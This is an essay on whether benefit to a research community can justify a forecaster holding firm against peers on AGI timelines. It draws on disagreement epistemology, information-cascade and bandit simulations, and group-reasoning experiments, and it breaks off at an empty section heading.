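# Whether benefit to the group can justify holding firm on AGI timelines

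## The dissenting forecaster and the argument from group benefit

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. An AGI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches some stated level of general capability. A forecaster might give one probability that this happens by 2030, a higher one that it happens by 2040, and perhaps some chance that it never happens. Press reports tend to give a single date, often the median, which is the date by which the forecaster thinks AI is as likely as not to have reached that level.

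Well-informed people hold very different AGI timelines, and they read each other's. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and rational belief, have argued for well over a decade about whether someone should revise her opinion after learning that equally competent people hold a different one. Philosophers of science have often pointed out that a field can gain from members who refuse to revise theirs. It is less clear whether this benefit to the field justifies an individual forecaster in refusing.

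### When two timelines conflict

Two forecasts disagree only if they concern the same event, and much of the apparent spread in AGI timelines comes from people forecasting different events.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts made in April and May 2026 by a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records). The institute counts a system as AGI if it is on the market, outperforms a 90th-percentile human professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The panelists estimated the chance that more than half of them would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. The median expert said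 80%. Assuming this happens, the median expert put it at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, while the superforecasters' median year was 2047.

The condition is easy to lose. Multiply it back in and the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%, and their chance by 2039 about 20%. (These are rough figures, since the medians of two separate answers do not multiply exactly.)

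The other forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An Automated Coder exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. One person could consistently hold both the 2028 and 2050 forecasts by expecting AI to automate software engineering early but take another twenty years to automate the rest of office work at a tolerable price.

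A survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, published in September 2026 from answers collected in December 2024, included two questions that look nearly synonymous. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated only by 2098. The survey's organisers do not know why the two answers are 56 years apart, but suspect that definitions and phrasing account for part of the gap.

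The conditions a forecast assumes matter as much as its definitions. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project conceded that it had never been clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI development, and said it would assume from then on that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. A forecaster who expects regulation to slow development could give a later date without disagreeing with anything in the group's model.

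The short end of the range has moved since then. METR, an evaluation organisation with unusual access to Anthropic, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from it, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. All of them now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. That is roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human research team working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will at least match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027.

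Others have also shortened their timelines, again for different events. In December 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said AGI was five to ten years away; by October 2026 he was saying 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, moved his date from 2028 to 2027, but according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026), he was referring to when full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own better successors, becomes possible.

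Some disagreement remains even when the forecasts are compared on similar events. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, so he differs modestly from Lifland's group. Lifland's group differs much more from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. It gives AI at least a 35% chance of matching top human experts before 2028, while the panel's figures imply something like a 20% chance of AI matching 90th-percentile professionals, an easier standard, by 2039. Differences in price, market release and the no-slowdown assumption are unlikely to explain that whole gap. Timing may explain some of it, because the panelists answered half a year before METR's report.

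People also dispute the evidence itself, and can apparently reach different forecasts after reading the same charts. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmarks behind forecasts of short timelines overstate AI's abilities. His main evidence is the length of real research tasks inside OpenAI that AI completes 80% of the time. That length grew far more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

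### The restaurant bill

The standard example in the philosophy of disagreement is a much smaller dispute, over a restaurant bill. In *Disagreement and Public Controversy*, Christensen (2014) imagines two friends who have dined together for years. They always add 20%, split the bill evenly and work out the shares in their heads. When their answers have differed, they have checked with a calculator, and each has been right equally often. Tonight one gets $43 and the other gets $45, though neither is especially tired or has drunk more than usual.

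The friends are epistemic peers, meaning they are about equally well informed on the question and about equally competent at answering it. Christensen thinks the one who got $43 should now be much less confident in that answer, even if it is correct.

Suppose each friend calculates the bill correctly 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent. The chance that the first is right and the second wrong is 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75%, and the chance of the reverse is the same. Both are wrong 0.25% of the time. So when they disagree, the first friend is right in just under half the cases, and the confidence she is entitled to have in her answer falls from 95% to about 49%. The disagreement is evidence that her own reasoning may have gone wrong, because at least one of them made a mistake and nothing outside the disputed sum suggests it was the other friend.

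Under Christensen's independence requirement, she cannot argue that the bill comes to $43 each and so her friend must have made a mistake. The requirement is that people judge the credentials of those on each side without relying on their own reasoning about the disputed matter, and her calculation is part of that reasoning. People can still dismiss some opponents. Suppose a listener at a school music contest thinks Kirsten played better than Aksel, and the man in the next seat, who is Aksel's father, thinks the opposite. The listener may discount his opinion, because what she knows about parents does not depend on how she heard the two performances.

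Conciliationism is the view that disagreement with a peer requires moving one's credence (one's degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1) towards the peer's. In *The Puzzle of Scientific Disagreement*, Cocchiaro and Trpin give a precise version, on which someone with credence c1 who learns that an acknowledged peer has credence c2 should, other things being equal, adopt a new credence significantly closer to c2. Some conciliationists ask for a small shift, others for splitting the difference. Steadfastness means leaving one's credence unchanged.

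Holding firm has respectable defenders in special cases. Jennifer Lackey, whose argument Christensen discusses, imagines being extremely sure that a favourite restaurant is on one street when a friend who eats there just as often is sure it is on another. One of them must be badly confused or joking. She knows that she is sober and sincere but can't know this about her friend, so she has a reason to hold firm. This defence requires her to be nearly certain at the outset. Christensen, crediting Maja Spener, notes that it also weakens when many people disagree with her, because she can't seriously suppose that all of them are drunk or insincere.

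If peers had to match in every piece of evidence and every relevant ability, nobody would have a peer. Cocchiaro and Trpin therefore require only approximate equality in both, and two experienced timeline forecasters can meet that standard. Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2032, but philosophers have no simple way to check their answers either, and Christensen thinks they can still judge one another by training, command of the literature and skill in argument.

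Forecasters who appear to have equal evidence sometimes don't. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative. An outside forecaster is therefore not a METR evaluator's peer on the speed of research inside Anthropic. The outsider has reason to defer because the evaluator has seen more evidence, whether or not peers who disagree should split the difference.

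### Twenty per cent against sixty

Suppose a forecaster has studied the question on her own and puts the chance of a certain AGI event by the end of 2032 at 20%. A colleague who is her peer has independently estimated 60%. They agree on how to define the event and on whether the forecast assumes that nobody slows AI down.

Her own-evidence estimate, the probability she reaches before counting what anyone else thinks, is 20%. Her overall credence is the probability she holds after counting everything, including her colleague's opinion. If she splits the difference, her overall credence becomes (20 + 60) / 2 = 40%. (Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead gives about 38%, so the choice of formula makes little difference.) If she is steadfast, it stays at 20%. Lackey's defence doesn't help her, because 20% is far from the certainty that would make her colleague's answer look like a malfunction.

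Working forecasters already do something like this. In August 2026 Kokotajlo had to estimate how long AI's boost to programmers' speed, counting only the gain over unaided work, took to double. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested about three and a half months. He used five, according to the AI Futures Project, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, whose sense was that the doubling took longer. The group had also shifted a little in April because researchers at AI companies kept predicting early automation of their own work. It gave these predictions limited weight because many other researchers expected later dates, but it observed that if nobody at those companies had thought an Automated Coder possible by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it.

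### The argument

Against moving to 40%, the forecaster might offer a defence that does not dispute her colleague's competence at all:

1. Groups learn more when some of their members hold firm in the face of disagreement.
2. Her holding firm here would help her field in this way.
3. So she is justified in staying at 20%.

The first premise has a serious case behind it. Cocchiaro and Trpin focus on a conflict between epistemologists and philosophers of science. Many epistemologists call it irrational to hold firm against a peer, but philosophers of science often defend the practice because a community that agrees too early may settle on a false theory. Formal models of group learning bear on how large the benefit is and when it appears.

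The second premise is about her field at a given time, and it could easily be false. If everyone else says 60%, her 20% might keep the group considering a possibility it would otherwise neglect. If half the panel already says 20% or less, another low estimate adds very little. Both situations exist in AI forecasting, since a low estimate for 2032 would be ordinary on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel but would stand out at the AI Futures Project.

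Even if both premises are granted, the phrase "hold firm" is ambiguous. It can mean keeping a belief, in which case her overall credence stays at 20%. It can also mean continuing a line of work, such as building models in which progress stalls and looking for data that would support them, or publicly defending the long timeline in print and on panels. People who do one of these often do all three, which makes the differences easy to miss, but a person can do one without the others. A scientist can spend years on a hypothesis she thinks improbable, and a speaker can choose her tone for its effect. Hassabis, according to Tom's Guide, has acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to get governments and the public to take the technology more seriously.

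The argument's conclusion is about belief, but the cases that make its first premise attractive are often about something other than belief, such as which line of inquiry to pursue. Cocchiaro and Trpin illustrate the value of steadfastness with two teams that disagree about the mechanism of a rare disease, and suggest that it may be better for each to pursue its own line of inquiry until more evidence comes in. Both teams could do that while dividing their confidence evenly between the two hypotheses. Philosophers distinguish belief from attitudes such as acceptance (using a claim as a premise without necessarily believing it) and pursuit (working on a hypothesis to see whether it holds up), neither of which requires the forecaster to stay at 20%.

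Still, people may work and argue hard enough only for views they actually believe. Christensen allows in a footnote that philosophy may need people who defend their positions more vigorously than they would if their confidence were no higher than the evidence warrants, and that some of the benefit may be epistemic. But he describes that extra confidence as more than is rationally warranted. On his account, a forecaster who stays at 20% might help her field and still be irrational, so anyone who wants to get from the first two steps to the third has to explain how helping the field justifies her belief.

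## What groups gain from holdouts, and whether belief or inquiry produces it

The forecaster at 20% began her defence by claiming that groups learn more when some of their members hold firm. That could be true for several different reasons. A holdout may keep testing a hypothesis that everyone else would have dropped. Her objections may make her colleagues check their arguments more carefully. She may also show others where her own evidence points, which they would miss if she agreed with them.

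Suppose a second forecaster builds the same models, raises the same objections and reports the same evidence as the holdout, but her overall credence has moved to 40%. If the field learns just as much from her, the benefit comes from what a forecaster does, and staying at 20% adds nothing. Few people may be able to keep doing that work without the belief (psychologists have compared sincere dissenters with people who only play the role), but that is a claim about motivation, and it is weaker than the one the argument's first step seems to make.

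### The bones from Flores

In *The value of epistemic disagreement in scientific practice*, De Cruz and De Smedt (2013) argue that scientists can have good reason to hold firm against their peers. Their example is a dispute over the bones of very small hominins (humans and their extinct relatives) found in 2003 in a cave on the Indonesian island of Flores. The best skeleton, LB1, belonged to an adult about 1.06 metres tall whose brain was only slightly larger than a chimpanzee's. The excavators assigned it to a new species, *Homo floresiensis*, and thought its ancestors had shrunk during a long isolation, as large mammals on islands often do. Other specialists thought the bones came from modern humans with a growth disorder.

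The two camps had comparable expertise and access to the same published findings, but they interpreted almost everything differently. For example, the excavators blamed LB1's lopsided face on the weight of the soil on soft bone, while their critics blamed it on disease.

According to De Cruz and De Smedt, the disagreement led to new evidence. Defenders of the new species pointed to LB1's primitive wrist. Critics answered that a form of cretinism, a thyroid condition, can produce such a wrist. The defenders then compared the skeletons with people who had the condition, and reported that LB1's braincase and the proportions of its foot and thigh fell outside the range found in those people. Since neither camp could expect the other to accept its reading of the bones, researchers also looked for evidence that didn't depend on either reading. They found stone tools a million years old, which showed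 that hominins were on Flores early enough for the new-species account to be possible.

The dispute also led people to re-examine their assumptions. Critics had argued that LB1's brain was too small for ordinary island dwarfing, because a dwarfed mammal's brain usually shrinks less than its body. Later work on dwarfed hippopotamuses showed that the relationship was more complicated. The critics also raised medical causes of a primitive wrist, which the defenders had not considered. The defenders, in turn, pointed out that the critics had overlooked how much the brains of people with microcephaly (an abnormally small head and brain) vary.

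De Cruz and De Smedt think these benefits are much less available to a scientist who defers or suspends judgment, and that scientists therefore have a reason to keep their beliefs. Their history can't establish this because it has no comparison group of specialists who suspended judgment, as the philosopher Derek Turner recommends in such cases, and kept measuring wrists. Justin, Šešelja and colleagues (2025), in *The Mix Matters*, object that finding new evidence and scrutinising old evidence are both kinds of inquiry and that neither is a state of belief. Someone who thinks the two hypotheses equally likely has good reason to look for a bone that would decide between them, and arguably more reason than someone who is nearly sure what it will show.

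The benefit of catching blind spots is harder to separate from belief. De Cruz and De Smedt explain it partly by people's tendency to look especially hard for flaws in evidence against what they already think. If they are right, a convinced opponent may find a mistake that a neutral colleague would miss, but the same bias makes her worse at judging her own case. They cite a study of molecular biologists who tended to dismiss anomalous data as errors or experimental artifacts. They also cite work suggesting that people reason better when they have to argue against someone. A person can do that on behalf of a view she thinks is merely possible.

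They recommend something milder than steadfastness. They say disagreement is especially valuable when a scientist doesn't defer immediately but stays open to her peer's evidence and arguments. A forecaster could follow that advice by examining her colleague's model closely before moving to 40%.

### Evidence that colleagues cannot see

A different case for holdouts comes from economics. An information cascade starts when people find it rational to ignore their own evidence and copy those who acted before them. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024) explain it with a queue of people who each decide in turn whether to adopt something. Each person has a private signal that is right with the same probability p, somewhat above one half, and can see earlier people's choices but not their signals.

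Ann goes first and follows her signal. Bob can work out her signal from her choice. If his own signal agrees with hers, he makes the same choice, and if it conflicts, the evidence is balanced and he tosses a coin. Suppose both adopt. Carol knows that Ann's signal was favourable and that Bob's probably was too, so she adopts even if her own signal is unfavourable. Dan can therefore learn nothing about Carol's signal from her choice. He is in the same position she was in, so he adopts whatever his own signal is, and so does everyone after him.

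The group can easily end up wrong this way. If each person's signal is right with probability p, the group settles on the right choice with probability p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]. When signals are right 70% of the time, this is about 75%, so a queue of a thousand people is only about five percentage points more likely to be right than one person alone. If they could all see one another's signals, they would almost certainly get the right answer.

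Now suppose Bob slightly overrates his own signal, and the others know this. When his signal conflicts with Ann's, he follows his own instead of tossing a coin. His choice now always reveals his signal, so from Carol onwards people make better decisions on average. Bernardo and Welch (2001), in *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs*, use this effect to explain how overconfidence survives. Their overconfident "entrepreneurs" ignore the herd and so reveal their private signals to everyone else, but they make more mistakes and die more often. The proportion of entrepreneurs that is best for the group depends on the group's size, how overconfident the entrepreneurs are and how accurate private signals are.

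Bob's mistaken belief about himself causes the benefit here, but Carol learns from his choice, which he could also have made with an accurate view of his abilities. When he would otherwise have tossed a coin, the two options look equally good to him, so he loses nothing by following his own signal.

*How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2017) uses a model without overconfidence. Some people in the queue are "revealers", who announce their private signal whatever others have done, and nobody else knows who they are. The group eventually learns the truth if the person in position t is a revealer with probability c/t, for a suitable constant c. If revealers appear too often, they keep adding their own errors, and if they become rare too quickly, the group can stay stuck on the wrong answer. At the best rate, the probability that the person in position t guesses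 wrong also falls in proportion to 1/t.

The number of revealers needed grows only with the logarithm of the group's size, so a group of ten thousand needs roughly twice as many as a group of a hundred. In the model, revealers only have to act on their own signals. Peres and colleagues point out that modest overconfidence, where entrepreneurs still give some weight to other people, leaves a lasting chance of a wrong cascade. In this setting, a forecaster who tried to help by being a little stubborn would not be stubborn enough. She could help as much as a more stubborn forecaster by announcing her signal, whatever she believed.

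Forecasters usually publish probabilities, which fall on a continuous range. When people can choose from such a range, a small difference in evidence normally leads to a small difference in what they do. Others can then infer the evidence, and Bikhchandani and colleagues find that cascades typically don't form. Rounding can bring cascades back. In one of their examples, where each signal is right only 51% of the time, going from three evenly spaced options to 49, about two percentage points apart, makes the outcome no better. Forecasters who round to the nearest five points may therefore be hiding weak evidence without noticing. Decisions about whom to hire or what to fund are even coarser.

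Even exact probabilities can mislead people who average them carelessly. Suppose the first forecaster on a panel publishes 60%, and everyone after her has evidence that on its own supports 20%. Each later forecaster averages her own 20% with all the forecasts already published. The second publishes 40%, the third averages 60, 40 and 20 and also gets 40%, and so does everyone after her. Each new forecast repeats part of the first, so ten forecasters publish one forecast of 60% and nine of 40%, even though the estimates based on each forecaster's own evidence average 24%.

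Readers could undo this if they knew exactly how the forecasters had averaged, but they seldom know. Holding firm at 20% would prevent the problem. So would publishing 20% as an own-evidence estimate next to an overall credence of 40%, because later forecasters could average the own-evidence estimates and ignore the overall credences.

Something similar is true of experts whom outsiders consult. Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that when experts judge the evidence for themselves, their joint testimony becomes more reliable, other things being equal, and that laypeople and experts in other fields benefit. Suppose three experts are each right 70% of the time. If they err independently, the majority is right 78% of the time. If two of them just repeat the first, the majority is right 70% of the time, and the outsider has no way to tell that she has heard only one opinion.

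Dellsén later described his case as altruistic and qualified, since it covers only people whom others might consult on the question, a group that clearly includes timeline forecasters. To make sense of the ideal, he also develops a notion of "expert acceptance", which suggests that experts must keep the position they contribute in that role independent. Wright argues that Dellsén's result is wrong, and that groups of experts also benefit from a wider range of relevant perspectives. A forecaster who contributes her own reading of the evidence can serve either purpose, even if she has privately given her colleagues' readings equal weight.

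### Douven's trade-off

The remaining benefit, that a field with holdouts tests more hypotheses, is the one that philosophers have mostly studied by simulation. An influential early model, which Igor Douven published in 2010, asks how close a group of agents gets to the truth about some quantity τ, which lies between 0 and 1. Each agent has an opinion about τ. In every round it updates that opinion by the following rule, as Justin and colleagues set it out:

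new opinion = α × (average of all opinions within ε of its own) + (1 − α) × (noisy reading of τ)

Each agent averages its own opinion with those of peers whose opinions are within ε of its own. It then combines that average with new data, and α is the weight it gives the average. Douven's steadfast agents ignore everyone who disagrees with them (ε = 0) and give their old opinion and the new data equal weight (α = 0.5). His conciliatory agents average with peers within 0.1 of them (ε = 0.1) and give that average a weight of 0.9 (α = 0.9).

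The steadfast agents quickly got moderately close to the truth and then stopped improving, while the conciliators took longer but ended up much closer. Douven concluded that nothing very general can be said about the right response to disagreement, and that it depends on whether one wants speed or accuracy. In a follow-up with Christoph Kelp, Douven again suggested that the answer may depend on the purposes of an investigation.

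Most of the trade-off between speed and accuracy seems to come from α, which has little to do with disagreement. Without noise, each round multiplies an agent's distance from the truth by roughly α, so after ten rounds an agent with α = 0.5 keeps about 0.1% of its initial error and one with α = 0.9 keeps about 35%. But an agent with α = 0.5 also puts half of every noisy reading into its opinion, so its opinion never settles. The same trade-off would appear if no agent listened to any other. When Justin and colleagues gave both groups α = 0.5, the conciliators were at least as accurate as the steadfast agents, and speed depended mainly on α.

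They also object that Douven's agents do not keep track of how much evidence they have. Under the steadfast setting, an agent that starts at 0.5 and receives the readings 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 ends up at 0.7, because the last reading counts for half. The plain average of the readings is 0.6.

The model is also hard to apply to the two forecasters because their estimates are 0.4 apart, four times the distance at which Douven's conciliators stop taking each other's estimates into account. In his simulation, the two would ignore each other under either policy. The simulated agents also don't choose what to investigate. They receive readings of τ whatever they believe, so the model can't show whether disagreement keeps neglected hypotheses under test.

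### Two slot machines

Bandit models, which Kevin Zollman introduced to the philosophy of science in 2007, do include that choice. Each of two slot machines ("one-armed bandits") stands for a theory or method and pays out at a fixed rate that the agents don't know. In each round, an agent picks a machine, tests it, shares the results and updates its estimates. If everybody always plays the machine that looks better, a run of bad luck can lead the whole group to abandon the better one. Nobody tests it after that, so the group gets no evidence that could correct the mistake.

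Zollman found that groups do better when they keep testing both machines for a while before settling on one. He called this transient diversity, and in a 2010 paper he showed two ways to get it. The agents can start with extreme beliefs that take a lot of evidence to shift, or they can communicate less, so that a misleading result doesn't reach everyone at once. When he combined the two, the group could stay divided indefinitely. Stubborn belief can therefore produce diversity, but so can an ordinary delay in hearing about other people's results.

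Justin and colleagues designed *The Mix Matters* to separate belief from inquiry. They add two steps to each round. After the agents share their data and update on them, they also share their credences and may adjust to one another. Steadfast agents ignore the credences. Under "Belief Conciliation", each agent adopts the group's average credence for each machine. Under "Resilience Conciliation", an agent keeps its estimate but treats it as if it rested on fewer tests, so that new evidence moves it more easily. An estimate of 50% after 20 tests is much easier to shift than one after 20,000, and disagreement makes an agent treat the second more like the first.

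The researchers then combined these three ways of responding to disagreement with three ways of choosing what to test:

- Under the Credence-Based Norm, agents always test the machine they think is better.
- Under the Epsilon Greedy Norm, they do the same except that on 0.5% of occasions they test the other machine.
- Under the Rational Inertia Norm, they stay with their current machine until the other has looked better for a set number of rounds, initially ten.

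One machine paid out with probability 0.501 and the other with probability 0.500. Groups had 3 to 12 members, all in contact with one another, and each member ran 1,000 tests per round for 10,000 rounds. To make the agents disagree at the start, the researchers gave each one a random number of imaginary successes and failures, each between 1 and 250. An agent with 50 successes and 200 failures starts out estimating a 20% chance of success. The researchers ran every combination of settings 1,000 times and counted how often the whole group ended up on the better machine.

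This problem is hard because the observed success rate in a batch of 1,000 tests typically differs from the true rate by about 0.016, sixteen times the difference between the machines. Early rounds are therefore often misleading.

When agents always tested the machine they thought better, conciliators did significantly worse than steadfast agents. Conciliators all agreed after averaging their credences, so they all tested the same machine. If early results misled them, they stopped learning about the better machine and were unlikely to return to it. Resilience Conciliation was similarly harmful without any averaging, because agents whose estimates change easily all follow the latest evidence and soon reach similar estimates.

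With 0.5% exploration, the difference disappeared and steadfastness brought no further benefit. Conciliators still agreed with one another, but they kept collecting evidence about the machine they had all rejected. For ten agents over 10,000 rounds, that rate gives about 500 turns on the rejected machine, or half a million tests. Groups of most sizes still sometimes failed, so the difference did not disappear simply because exploration had made the problem too easy.

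Under Rational Inertia with a wait of ten rounds, both kinds of agent did better than under the Credence-Based Norm, but the steadfast ones stayed ahead. With a wait of 50 rounds, a group of ten conciliators found the better machine 93.1% of the time, compared with 95.7% for a steadfast group. The margins of error are 1.6 and 1.3 points, so a small real difference probably remains. Justin and colleagues report that this difference shrinks as the wait gets longer. An agent that keeps testing a machine it no longer thinks best is holding firm in what it tests, even though it has changed its belief.

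The first step of the forecaster's argument therefore holds in these simulations when group members work only on what they believe, a condition she hasn't mentioned. When members regularly work on ideas they don't believe, steadfast belief helps the group little or not at all.

Justin and colleagues connect their results with what Conor Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and David Danks call the independence thesis: rational individuals can form irrational groups, and irrational individuals can form rational ones. De Cruz and De Smedt take a possible historical example from Philip Kitcher. Joseph Priestley may have been unreasonable to defend the phlogiston theory of combustion for as long as he did, even though his work proved valuable to chemistry. The thesis makes it easier to believe that holdouts help but harder to conclude that they are justified, since it allows a group to do well precisely because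 a member is irrational.

### When biased belief helps

In *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?* (2024), Nathan Gabriel and Cailin O'Connor used similar network models to study agents who tend to disregard results that fit badly with their current beliefs. Moderate confirmation bias often improved what the group learned, but stronger bias could damage it. The bias affects how agents update their beliefs, so the benefit to the group in these models does come from distorted belief.

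The bias helps the group by keeping agents from abandoning an option after the first discouraging results, so the group continues to collect evidence about it. This is another case of transient diversity, and *The Mix Matters* suggests that a little deliberate exploration would make much of the bias unnecessary. That is an inference from one model to another, though, and it could fail if real agents won't explore.

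The bias also differs from steadfastness about peers. Steadfast agents in *The Mix Matters* accept every test result and ignore only one another's opinions, whereas Gabriel and O'Connor's agents ignore data. If the forecaster relied on their result, she would be defending a habit of paying too little attention to evidence for shorter timelines, which is much more than she set out to defend.

Carlos Santana's 2021 paper on strategic disagreement supports the opposite conclusion. He also used a bandit model, but as Justin and colleagues note, his agents learn which machine the others are testing but not what the others believe. That is enough for them to divide up the work. An agent who sees nine colleagues testing one machine can decide to try the other, even if she agrees with all nine about which is probably better.

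Sometimes people can't separate work from belief so easily. Justin and colleagues point out that exploration may be too expensive in experimental physics, and that it can be unethical for doctors to keep giving patients a drug they believe is much worse than the alternative. Forecasters face fewer of these obstacles. Building a model in which AI progress stalls takes time, but it doesn't harm patients. Taken literally, an exploration rate of 0.5% would take up a little over one working day of a forecaster's year, though there is no reason to expect the right rate for forecasting to match a simulation parameter.

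### Forecasters have no levers to pull

The biggest difference between these models and AGI timelines is that agents in the models choose between two experiments they can repeat, such as playing one of two slot machines. Whether AI reaches some level by the end of 2032 will be settled only once, so forecasters can't observe how often it happens.

In a bandit model, the worst outcome is that a group gives up on the better machine and stops getting evidence about it. Much of the evidence about AI, by contrast, keeps arriving whatever forecasters believe. METR, for example, published its October assessment of Anthropic for people with long and short timelines alike. A field that wrongly settled on 60% would still see new models, benchmark results and company revenues, any of which might show that it was wrong.

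Other evidence exists only because somebody decided to collect it. Measurements of how AI performs on real research tasks, which Naam contrasts with the more familiar benchmarks, are expensive and require access to a company's internal work. Someone also has to build models of possible bottlenecks. If everyone who might do this work came to think it pointless, the field could suffer the kind of loss seen in the simulations. The case for holdouts is therefore strongest where evidence about a neglected possibility takes deliberate effort to gather, and in those cases the benefit comes from the effort.

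*The Mix Matters* also leaves out a major reason for listening to peers. Its agents share all their test results, so a colleague's credence adds only the imaginary record that colleague started with. A real colleague's 60% may reflect arguments the forecaster hasn't understood or experience she lacks. Ignoring it could make her forecast less accurate, and the simulation cannot capture this loss of accuracy.

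It also doesn't test a lone holdout, because it compares groups in which everyone is steadfast with groups in which everyone conciliates. The forecaster's second step is about what she alone would add. De Cruz and De Smedt cite a model by Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon in which populations that mix mavericks, who pursue unpopular strategies, with conformists, who follow successful ones, outperform populations of only one kind. In that model too, someone is a maverick because of the research she does.

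Finally, the simulations measure only where a group stands after 10,000 rounds, so its errors along the way don't count. But governments and companies are using AGI timelines now. A steadfast panel that reached the truth in 2031 would have given them worse probabilities in 2026 than its members' combined evidence supported.

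## The case that group benefit can justify keeping a belief

Christensen thought that a stubborn believer might help her field and still be irrational. Some philosophers disagree because they think helping the field can itself be a reason to keep the belief, and the kind of reason that matters for knowledge.

### Arguing for one's own side

People often interpret evidence to suit the conclusion they want, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Hallsson (2018), in *Disagreement and motivated reasoning*, argues that this habit can be useful in a group whose members disagree. Each member looks for arguments for her own side and mistakes in the other, so together they examine more of the case than any of them would alone. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who think the function of reasoning is to justify ourselves to other people, compare the individual reasoner to a lawyer, and a court learns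 more from hearing partisan lawyers on both sides than from hearing only one.

If the forecaster gave way as soon as she learned that her colleague disagreed, she might stop investigating. Hallsson concludes that the benefits of deliberation can give someone an epistemic reason to maintain her confidence, as long as doing so promotes fruitful deliberation. An epistemic reason concerns truth or knowledge, rather than, say, the comfort of agreeing with friends.

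The experimental evidence that disagreement helps groups is fairly good. Much of it uses a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Participants see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, and are told that each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to say which cards they would need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7. Most people don't choose the 7, although a vowel on its back would break the rule, and many choose the 4, which can't break it.

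In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave this kind of problem to 143 students, 32 of them working alone and the rest in 20 groups of five or six. Only 9% of the students working alone (3 of 32) got it right, compared with 75% of the groups (15 of 20). A single clever member per group can't easily explain this, because if 9% of students can solve the problem alone, a group of six has only about a 43% chance of including one of them. The samples are small, but some groups apparently argued their way to an answer that none of their members would have found alone.

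Other experiments suggest why. Erica Dawson, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan found in 2002 that people did far better on the card problem when the rule implied that they would die early. They wanted the rule to be false, so they looked for the card that could refute it. In 2016 Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues asked people to assess other participants' arguments about reasoning problems, but included one of each person's own earlier arguments, presented as someone else's. Of those who didn't notice, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected their own argument, and they rejected it more often when it was bad.

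An experiment that Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues published in 2006 comes closer to the forecasters' situation, because no participant started with all the evidence. They asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates, and divided up the information so that nobody could identify the best candidate from her own share. Groups hardly ever chose the best candidate when all their members began with the same wrong favourite. They did so more often when members began with different favourites, even if all of those were wrong. So a person's mistaken opinion can help her group even when nobody else in it holds the right one.

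None of this shows that she has to stay confident after learning that the others disagree. In the job-candidate experiment, the groups differed in what their members thought before the discussion, and nobody told any group to split the difference and then keep arguing. In the card experiment, groups could agree on the right answer only because members with wrong answers gave them up. Steadfastness allows that, since a steadfast person can still change her mind when she hears a good argument. But the result doesn't show whether a group would have done worse if its members had lowered their confidence at the outset and argued anyway.

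In *Arguments, more than confidence, explain the good performance of reasoning groups* (2014), Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Mercier showed people arguments against their answers without indicating how confident the arguer was. Many switched to the right answer, and hardly any switched to a wrong one. In groups, the member with the right answer nearly always persuaded the others, whether or not she was the most confident.

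Apart from how arguments affect listeners, confidence could still matter to the person who has to come up with them, and here Hallsson has some support. In a 2002 experiment with 201 employees and managers, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues compared groups that contained a real dissenter with groups that appointed a devil's advocate. Real dissent did more to stop a group from looking only for information that supported its favourite option. But a forecaster who has moved to 40% still thinks her own reading of the evidence points to 20%, knows why, and may very much want to find out whether her colleague has missed something. This makes her different from a devil's advocate, and the experiment didn't include anyone like her.

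The card problem also has an answer that almost anyone can recognize as right once somebody explains why the 7 matters, so a group can let its members argue as partisans and still expect to reach it. Nobody can show a colleague anything so decisive about whether AGI will arrive by 2032, so partisan argument on that question could go on for years, with both sides getting better at arguing.

Hallsson doesn't claim that motivated reasoning makes the reasoner herself more rational. Elsewhere in the dissertation, he discusses belief polarization, in which people who disagree move further apart after looking at the same evidence. He argues that when they are well aware of the disagreement, the biased reading that drives them apart is incompatible with rationality, and the more extreme beliefs they end up with are neither reliable nor supported by the evidence. If the forecaster argues for 20% all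 winter and notices in spring that she has drifted to 10%, Hallsson doesn't defend the drift. He defends the original 20% only while the deliberation is fruitful, so his defence no longer applies once she and her colleague are repeating themselves.

### Benefits that come later

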